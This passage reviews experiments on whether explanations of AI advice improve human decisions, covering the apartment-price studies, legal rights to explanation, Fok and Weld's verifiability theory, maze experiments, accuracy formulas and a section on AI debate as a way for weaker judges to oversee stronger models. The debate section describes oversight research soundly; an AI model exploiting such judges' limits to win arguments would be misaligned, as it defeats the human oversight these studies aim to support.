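*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant. The explanations seem to have made people slightly more willing to follow advice in general, which raises appropriate reliance on average when enough of the advice is right.

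Buijsman replies that these studies tested explanation methods that didn't explain anything. On most philosophical accounts, a person who grasps an explanation of something becomes better at predicting it. Buijsman reports that explanations didn't help people predict a system's outputs for new inputs in tests by Chromik and colleagues (2021) and van der Waa and colleagues (2021). If people never came to understand the system, the experiments can't show how understanding it would have affected their decisions.

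This is a fair point about the experiments, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose among the methods available now. It also assumes that explanations work by making the system understandable. The paragraph about the ragged border could help the doctor with the diagnosis even if the doctor still couldn't predict the classifier's next label. Schemmer and colleagues think something like this happened in their experiment. They suggest that the highlighted words taught participants about the task itself, so that participants were learning from the AI more than judging it.

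### A model that people could predict

Buijsman's reply would be more convincing if people who could predict a system were also better at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple model:

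price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants saw this formula along with each prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Two more groups had a model that used eight features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, and again only one of the groups saw the formula. All the participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for almost all the apartments. Any differences between the groups on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

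In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's prediction much more accurately than the other groups (p < 0.001). People who could see the eight-feature formula were the least accurate, even though they had more information about their model than anyone else.

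On ordinary apartments, the participants who could best predict the model's output followed it no more closely than those given an eight-feature model with a hidden formula (p = 0.5). Participants in general would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers had also included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

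which is far too much, because few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Anyone who could see the formula could also see where the error came from. Yet people who saw a formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't (p = 0.003).

That apartment was invented, so it had no true price. But a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature formula valued it at $1,190,000. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and those who could see a formula made larger errors than those who couldn't.

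The second experiment had 750 new participants and used prices closer to the American average. Again, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the bad prediction for the invented apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. This suggested that the formula had distracted people from noticing the odd layout. The fourth experiment tested that idea by warning some of its 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula again did worse. Participants who were warned corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to how they did.

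A defender of explanations can point out that the harm came from distraction and that a one-line warning removed it. But even after the warning, people who could see the formula did no better than the others, so being able to predict the model's output gave them no measurable advantage. Buijsman could answer that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because knowing that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom is different from knowing why that is usually about right. That answer is consistent, but it leaves open what else understanding requires and whether people with that understanding would make better decisions.

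The experiments used lay people and one simple kind of model, so doctors with a different tool might behave differently. The way Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments also favours Buijsman. They looked at the formula and saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. So the formula helped researchers find the model's mistakes when they were deliberately looking for them, but it didn't help participants who were working through a series of estimates.

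### What institutions owe to people

The procedural arguments for explanation don't depend on accuracy, so they don't show that explanations make decisions more likely to be correct. If a housing office used an opaque system that always offered apartments to the right families, a family on the waiting list might still object that nobody can tell them why they are waiting or what would change their position. Several philosophers Buijsman discusses would consider this a fair complaint.

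Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves. They need to understand the rules to pursue their goals within them, and after a decision, they need to know the reasons for it so that they can challenge mistakes or unfair treatment. Vaassen (2022) makes a related argument about autonomy, that people can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't know how decisions about them depend on what they do. Lazar (2024) argues that those who use AI to make decisions about others exercise power over them, and that in a democracy this power has to be legitimate as well as beneficial. Even a system that served the common good would fall short of that standard if the people subject to it had no explanation of its decisions.

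Institutions could instead explain the system in general and leave individual outputs unexplained. Loi and colleagues (2021), and Buijsman in earlier work, propose that institutions publish what a system is for, how they translated that goal into a technical target, how well it performs and what biases it has. With this information, the family could argue that the housing office shouldn't use the system. Buijsman now thinks this is not enough, because the family still couldn't challenge the reasoning in their own case, and a generally acceptable system can make mistakes in individual cases.

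Chan (2023) applies the argument to medicine, holding that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment recommendation to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and provides a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist can't say. But Ankolekar also argues that patients seldom need a description of the algorithm, and that they need to know the system's recommendation, its confidence level, whether it performs worse for people like them, and the alternatives. A doctor can tell them most of this without explaining how the system reached its output.

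European law mostly gives rights to the people whom decisions affect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions "based solely on automated processing" and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this right requires Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data in a form that person can understand. The court added that handing over a complex formula doesn't meet this duty. Article 14 of the AI Act is partly about outcomes. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to overreliance and override the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when certain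 high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Ankolekar, writing in March 2026, describes its obligations as phasing in through 2027. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them.

These laws may give patients less than they expect. Ankolekar notes that a doctor usually makes the final decision, so the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not apply. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Ankolekar thinks the AI Act partly fills this gap. But Article 86 of the Act covers only listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Its wording may exclude a skin classifier that counts as high-risk only because it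 is a medical device.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman accepts that current methods don't explain opaque systems well enough to meet these demands. Strictly requiring explanations would therefore keep these systems out of all high-stakes decisions, including those they would improve. Buijsman also concedes that if people get better results with an opaque system than with any explainable process, despite the difficulty of relying on it properly, there is no outcome-based argument against using it.

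Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the final decision. The AI system that supports the decision can remain opaque, provided its output doesn't essentially amount to the decision. In one of Buijsman's examples, an AI system helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting conditions to consider and tests that would reduce their uncertainty, without telling them whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors decide from the test results, which they understand and can explain to the patient.

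In another example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI advice, so every customer with a rejected claim can hear the reasons from the person who rejected it. Nobody has to explain the automatic payments, because the customers have nothing to contest.

A skin clinic could do something similar by letting its classifier choose which moles a doctor should biopsy. The biopsy would then justify the diagnosis, and the doctor could explain it without mentioning the classifier. But this only moves the opaque output to an earlier stage. If the classifier misses a melanoma, there will be no biopsy and perhaps no decision to question. The same is true if a sepsis system fails to suggest the right test. Clinicians would still have to notice the omission, and Buijsman assumes they will keep the skill to know which tests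 a patient needs.

The solution also requires some other evidence for the decision. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is a melanoma, but a doctor who acts on one of the kidney-failure predictions that Grote mentions may be able to cite little besides the model's track record.

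## The view that explanations help only when they let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of AI advice helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct. In their theory, how well the explanation describes the system's reasoning matters much less. A biopsy does a similar job when it settles whether a mole is a melanoma, whatever made a classifier suspect one.

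Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only a "yes" can either believe it or solve the maze, and if they solve it, they didn't need the AI. When the AI also draws its path, the person can check it by tracing the line. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is certainly yes. If it crosses a wall, they can ignore it and solve the maze themselves. They only have to solve the maze when the AI's path fails, so they can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Avery, in their other example, gained in the same way from a system that was right only 10% of the time.

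### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, whose solutions seem to be hard to find but are easy to check. An example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. There are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, ways to colour a map of 50 regions. Clever methods can skip many of them, but the search time probably still grows exponentially with the size of the map. Checking a finished colouring only requires comparing each pair of neighbours, and a flat map of 50 regions has at most 144 pairs.

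The finished colouring and the highlighted path through the maze are both certificates, meaning evidence that makes an answer quick to verify. It doesn't matter whether the computer found them with a brilliant method or a lucky guess.

A list of weighted features usually doesn't let people check the answer. Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the list shows that the defendant's age and three previous convictions weighed most. A judge can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction is right, because many people of that age with three convictions don't reoffend.

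Fok and Weld use two examples of highlighted text to show that an explanation's format doesn't determine whether it lets people check the answer. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. In the other, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so to catch the mistake the reader has to read the rest of the review, which means doing the whole task themselves.

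Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze would still help, because it leaves only a short stretch to search. They expect an explanation to help much less when a person must decide which of three exits has the shortest path from the start and the AI draws a path to only one. They think drawing the shortest path to all three would solve this, but a person would still have to trust that no shorter paths existed.

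How much a person can verify depends on what they know. Fok and Weld draw on the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group needs a shared system of language or mathematics and enough information to solve the problem. The members who couldn't solve it must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who did needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A lay person reading about a mole's ragged border may not know enough to recognise a correct diagnosis, though a dermatologist would.

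An explanation can occasionally help by exposing a blatant error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. The AI may be wrong for a believable reason, as with the benign mole whose halves didn't match. It may also reach the correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the answer. Even a person who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch.

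### Twenty-nine experimental results

Fok and Weld tested the theory against 29 results from earlier experiments. For each result, they recorded whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer and whether people with AI advice and explanations did better than either people or the AI alone.

| Did people and AI together beat both alone? | Results | Examples of tasks | Explanations that allowed verification |
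|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | Pretrial detention, lending, spotting fake reviews, sepsis treatment | None |
| Yes, but plain advice with a confidence score also achieved this | 3 | Judging film reviews, logic questions, classifying images | None |
| Yes | 5 | Quiz trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes | All five |

The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could have classified some of them differently. They classed written reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment and verifiable in another, where people could also interact with the AI. They classed written reasons for logic questions as unverifiable, although a careful reader can check an argument step by step. The match would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had classified the explanations, or if someone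 had compared how long checking and solving took.

Some possible counterexamples are not in the table. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw highlighted words did better with advice than either they or the AI did alone, even though highlighted words can't establish that a review is fake. The gain was small, but on a strict reading of the theory there should have been none. Senoner and colleagues also found that heat maps helped factory workers and radiologists, although Fok and Weld class heat maps as unverifiable.

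### The cost of checking

A better test is to vary only how hard an answer is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) did this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Like Dell'Acqua, they assume that people check advice only if the benefit seems worth the effort, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough.

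This view could explain why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. Deciding whether a film review is positive is so easy that an explanation saves little work. An LSAT question is hard, but following a written argument for the answer may be as hard as answering the question.

Participants had to find the correct one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, about as accurate as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw a line showing the path to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

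On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions (estimated reduction 0.16, 95% credible interval −1.68 to 2.17). On mazes of 50 by 50, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the line (estimated reduction 1.74, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). These estimates are in the units of the statistical model, not percentage points. People also got more of the large mazes right when they saw the line, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

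The researchers also expected the line to help in medium mazes (25 by 25), but the results showed no clear benefit. The estimate was 0.92, with an interval of −0.31 to 2.08. Because that interval is also consistent with a fair-sized benefit, the result isn't strong evidence against the theory.

In the second experiment, another 170 people got the AI's path as written directions ("left, up, right…") instead of a line. On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than the people who saw lines, and did no better than people with no explanation. The directions and the line both described the AI's route, but the line was much easier to compare with the walls.

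In a small third experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version had about 45 chances to accept a wrong suggestion and never did. However, a program that can detect its own path crossing a wall could withdraw the answer instead. The result is better evidence that people reject suggestions that are obviously wrong than that developers can make errors obvious.

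Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward for being right, paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved correctly. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. In a final experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation. They valued a line about 19 credits more than written directions, and about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones. So people seem to recognise which explanations save them effort.

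These results came from a setting that favours the theory. The stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the mazes, and every wrong answer came with a visible fault. By contrast, a language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a paragraph that has no obvious fault. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than the task takes to do, and may need to build some.

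A later experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025) used partial explanations to make people do some of the reasoning themselves. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing a system so that people must think before they accept its advice. De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. The effect also depended on how much they generally liked thinking hard.

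De Jong considers this consistent with the maze experiments, since people again weighed effort against benefit. But it complicates the advice to save explanations for hard tasks. A complete path helps most in a large maze because people no longer have to search for one. A partial explanation still leaves them some of the work, which on a hard task may be more than they think they can manage.

### Checking without understanding

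If Fok and Weld are right, people can verify an answer without understanding why it is true or how anyone found it. A July 2026 result on the Jacobian conjecture is an unusually clear example. The conjecture is a long-standing claim in algebra about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

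The AI system Claude Fable helped find a map that breaks this rule. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers, where u stands for 1 + xy:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all end up at (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map isn't reversible and the conjecture is false. Anyone can use school arithmetic to confirm where the points go. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes more algebra but is still routine.

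The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". The map was harder to find, because the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them have to vanish. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed, and writes that the bare formula looks like "a massive miracle".

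Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with proof-checking software in an entry dated 20 July, the day the map was announced. Tao's post, a day later, gives a geometric account of why the map works, but he still has no completely satisfactory explanation for one crucial step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. These gaps gave mathematicians no reason to wait before accepting that the conjecture was false, because they had checked the counterexample.

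In their apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the model's formula. It was a complete and faithful explanation of how the model reached each price, but it gave participants no way to establish what an apartment would actually sell for.

This is why Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out an argument for it afterwards. A colleague can still check that argument, even though it isn't a faithful account of how they reached the answer. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't matter that GPT-4V wrote its paragraphs about moles without access to the classifier, as long as doctors could use the paragraphs to verify the diagnosis.

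A sceptic might reply that a path through a maze is the full answer rather than an explanation, and that "the second exit" is a summary of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the path is an explanation because the choice of exit follows logically from it. This is partly a dispute about a word, but it matters for what developers should build. If people need something to check, a source, a worked solution or a test case may be more useful than a better description of the system's internal workings.

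An experiment at Google DeepMind supports this view. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found, which they could use to check the facts themselves.

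### Answers that people cannot check in time

Even in a maze, an explanation may let people check only a "yes" answer. A valid path proves that the answer is yes, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the answer is no, because the AI may have missed a valid one. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to draw, so the person has to trust it or search the whole maze.

Medical explanations are usually less conclusive than this, because a doctor can check one of the reasons for a diagnosis without settling whether the diagnosis is correct. An explanation might say that a mole is melanoma because its border is ragged. If the doctor sees a ragged border, that is evidence of melanoma, but harmless moles can be irregular too. If the border is smooth, the explanation is wrong, but the mole could still be a melanoma.

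Forecasts are even harder to check. When a judge decides on bail or a bank decides on a loan, the event being predicted hasn't happened yet, and it may depend on chance or on circumstances that nobody has recorded. Fok and Weld accept this, and their theory implies that explanations will do little to make such decisions more accurate. This is a large exception, because bail and lending are among the decisions for which people most often demand explanations. There may still be good procedural reasons to demand them, but improving forecasts is a weak reason.

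The theory may be slightly too pessimistic here. A loan officer can check that the system used the right income, even without being able to verify that an applicant will default. If a list of important features includes an income of $30,000 and the applicant's payslips add up to $50,000, the officer has good reason to distrust the prediction. This check catches only errors in the data, and showing the officer the data without indicating how much each feature mattered might work nearly as well.

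### Using another AI to find the flaw

Some answers are hard to check only because people don't know where to look. A program may have hundreds of lines and fail on one unusual input. If a second AI system names that input, a person can trace the program on it and see the failure. That failure would be evidence that the AI's answer is wrong, which an invalid path through a maze is not.

Researchers have developed this idea as debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Researchers hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can evaluate an answer they couldn't have found on their own.

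Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only from the proposer. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points with three of five combinations of models and made no significant difference with the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

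The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less after seeing a critique and took the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This is close to what Fok and Weld would predict, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges were people. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement over a single critique.

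Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, as part of a set of experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

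Debate clearly did better here than one-sided advice, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

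*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Offering people two answers without the arguments seems less useful. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not significant.

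It isn't clear how much of the benefit of debate comes from checking. Someone reading short arguments about an unfamiliar technology can notice a contradiction, but can't confirm most of the facts, and may choose the side that sounds better. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate could help judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see, because the debaters presented evidence from it. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves.

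## How an explanation can change the accuracy of decisions

An explanation can raise accuracy by helping people check advice, but it can also do so just by making them trust the advice more. A simple formula separates the two effects. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mole is a melanoma, where anyone who rejects wrong advice automatically gets the right answer. It uses three quantities:

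- a is the AI's accuracy, the share of its advice that is right;
- f is how often the person follows right advice;
- w is how often the person follows wrong advice.

A person decides correctly either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)(1 − w).

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of every 100 moles correctly, and a doctor follows 80% of its right labels (f) and 70% of its wrong ones (w). The doctor gets 64 moles right by following the classifier and another 6 by rejecting it, for an accuracy of 70%. The difference f − w measures the doctor's discernment, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, and is only 10 percentage points here.

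### More trust without more discernment

Now suppose the classifier adds explanations, and the doctor follows 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 72 + 4 = 76%, although discernment is still 10 points. The doctor does better only because most of the labels are right. If the classifier were right half the time, the same change would leave the doctor's accuracy unchanged at 55%. If it were right 40% of the time, the doctor's accuracy would fall from 50% to 48%.

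In general, if both rates rise by d, the person gains a·d from following more right advice and loses (1 − a)·d from following more wrong advice. The change in accuracy is therefore

(2a − 1)·d.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same relationship for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. They also show that people can reach the same accuracy while relying on the AI in very different ways. In their hypothetical example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and two different explanations each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one explanation, people follow only 30% of the advice, and everything they follow is right. With the other, they follow 90% of the advice, including all the wrong advice.

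Real experiments can come close to the second pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which by the formula added 3.5 points to their accuracy. People also followed wrong advice slightly more often, which took away only 0.6 points.

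Some participants also saw separate AI assessments of each car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow both right advice (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and wrong advice (75.0% instead of 62.5%). Accuracy rose by 3.8 points even though discernment fell from 8.3 points to 5.0, a drop that may be noise. Agreement was no reason for extra trust, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often with or without it. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

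The gains and losses can also cancel out. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people seemed to follow both right and wrong recommendations more often when they also saw a predicted outcome, and their accuracy didn't change.

The assumption that extra trust raises both rates equally is a simplification, because an explanation can only change the decision of a doctor who would otherwise have disagreed with the label, and good doctors disagree mostly with wrong labels. Suppose the doctor alone would be right about 90 of every 100 moles, and the classifier about 80. Then the doctor is right in 10 more of their disagreements than the classifier is. If an explanation makes the doctor accept the classifier's label in an extra tenth of all disagreements, accuracy falls by one point. The change in accuracy is the extra rate of acceptance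 multiplied by (a − h), where a is the classifier's accuracy and h is the doctor's accuracy alone.

So extra trust can do harm even when the AI is right far more than half the time. Fok and Weld also conclude, without the formula, that explanations which merely increase trust tend to help when the AI is better than the person and hurt when it is worse.

### Doing better than the AI alone

The formula also gives the condition for beating the AI. If people followed all of its advice, their accuracy would be a. Each time they reject wrong advice, they rescue a decision that the AI would have got wrong, and each time they reject right advice, they spoil one. Their accuracy is therefore

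a + (1 − a)(1 − w) − a(1 − f).

People assisted by an AI are more accurate than the AI alone only if they correct its mistakes more often than they replace its correct answers with wrong ones. For complementary performance, they must also be more accurate than they would be without the AI.

The table shows the doctor's results with an explanation that lets the doctor check the classifier's answer. This explanation raises f to 95% and lowers w to 30%. The classifier alone gets 80 of the 100 moles right.

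| Per 100 moles | Wrong labels the doctor rejects | Right labels the doctor rejects | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| Explanation that only adds trust | 4 | 8 | 76 |
| Explanation that allows checking | 14 | 4 | 90 |

The condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is 80% accurate, people must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice, because the AI gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice. If it is 95% accurate, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. In the used-car experiment, people corrected wrong advice in 9.7% of decisions and rejected right advice in 20.8%, so they were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the AI.

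Schoeffer and colleagues derive a limit on how often people can overrule the AI and still be more accurate than it. An AI that is 90% accurate makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions. Anyone who overrules it more than 20 times must introduce more mistakes than they correct, even if they catch all 10. At 70% accuracy, the limit is 60.

People can also overrule the AI about as often as they should but choose the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. It measures the second by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where this is most likely to help. The paper applies this method to an earlier experiment with LSAT questions, in which people followed the AI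 too often. Doing so lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases. The explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. These estimates depend on how well an ideal decision-maker could have done, which researchers can only approximate. But if they are roughly right, explanations that only made these people more sceptical would have improved their accuracy only a little.

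### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ask how much an explanation could help at most. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how strongly each piece of evidence supports each answer and always makes the best decision given the evidence available. They measure the value of information by how much it improves this reasoner's expected results.

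Suppose 30 of every 100 moles at a clinic are melanomas. Of the 40 moles with ragged borders, 24 are melanomas, and of the 60 with smooth borders, 6 are. Without photographs, the ideal reasoner would call every mole harmless and be right 70% of the time. With photographs, the reasoner would call the ragged moles melanomas and the smooth ones harmless, and be right on 24 + 54 = 78 of every 100. Seeing the border therefore raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. If the classifier then adds a written explanation that the border is ragged, accuracy stays at 78% because the reasoner already knows this from the photograph.

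The argument works for any explanation that a program computes from the inputs and the AI's prediction, if the reasoner already has both. Call the inputs x, the prediction ŷ, the explanation z and the true answer s. Then

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ),

so the best decision is the same with or without z. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of information. The same reasoning applies to the prediction. An ideal reasoner who sees everything the AI used doesn't need its advice either.

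This means that such explanations help only by making up for human limitations. Real people can still benefit from them, just as they can from AI advice. For example, a line drawn through a maze saves most people a long search, though it would add nothing for someone who could solve any maze at a glance.

Guo and colleagues describe how explanations could help people with different limitations. Some people miss part of the evidence, like a doctor who overlooks a lesion's ragged border, and an explanation can make that evidence easier to take in. Others understand the evidence but choose unreliably, perhaps because they have little time. They can judge whether the AI is right by comparing its explanation with what they already know. But someone who doesn't know how the evidence or the AI's predictions relate to the true answer can't make that comparison, and needs direct information about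 the answer, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

An explanation can give even an ideal reasoner new evidence if it draws on something the reasoner hasn't seen. The classifier might have the patient's earlier photographs, and its explanation might include the fact that the mole has doubled in size since last year. A system's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it can help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that this depends on the value of the AI's information when combined with what the person already knows. A classifier with old photographs might help a doctor more than a slightly more accurate one that has only the current photograph.

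### Estimating the possible benefit before an experiment

Guo and colleagues recommend estimating how much an explanation could help before testing it. Researchers would first calculate how well an ideal reasoner could decide with all the evidence. They would then collect people's decisions without explanations and estimate how much of that evidence the decisions already reflect. An explanation can improve the decisions only by helping people use the rest. Finally, the researchers would run an experiment to measure how much of this possible improvement people achieve with the explanation.

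Guo and colleagues tried their method on data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their decisions without explanations reflected little of the available evidence. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure, but they applied it after the results were known.

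The hotel experiment also tested highlighting on randomly chosen words, which raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting gives no information about a review, so a likely reason for the gain is that participants trusted the AI more. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that the AI in this experiment was consistently more accurate than the participants. According to the formula, almost anything that made participants follow it more often would therefore have raised their accuracy.

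Guo and colleagues argue, against Fok and Weld, that an explanation can help people without letting them verify the answer, because it can help them use evidence they already have. Highlighting could in principle do this by drawing attention to a suspicious phrase. But real highlighting did only about 3 points better than random highlighting, and the confidence intervals overlap, so this experiment is weak evidence that highlighting helps in this way. The participants also remained less accurate than the AI, so the experiment is not a counterexample to Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance.

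People can also fail to use much of the information in the advice itself. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that, in one task, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the information that could have improved decisions. People's decisions contained about 15% when they worked alone and only about 30% when they saw the AI's predictions.

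### When attention is costly

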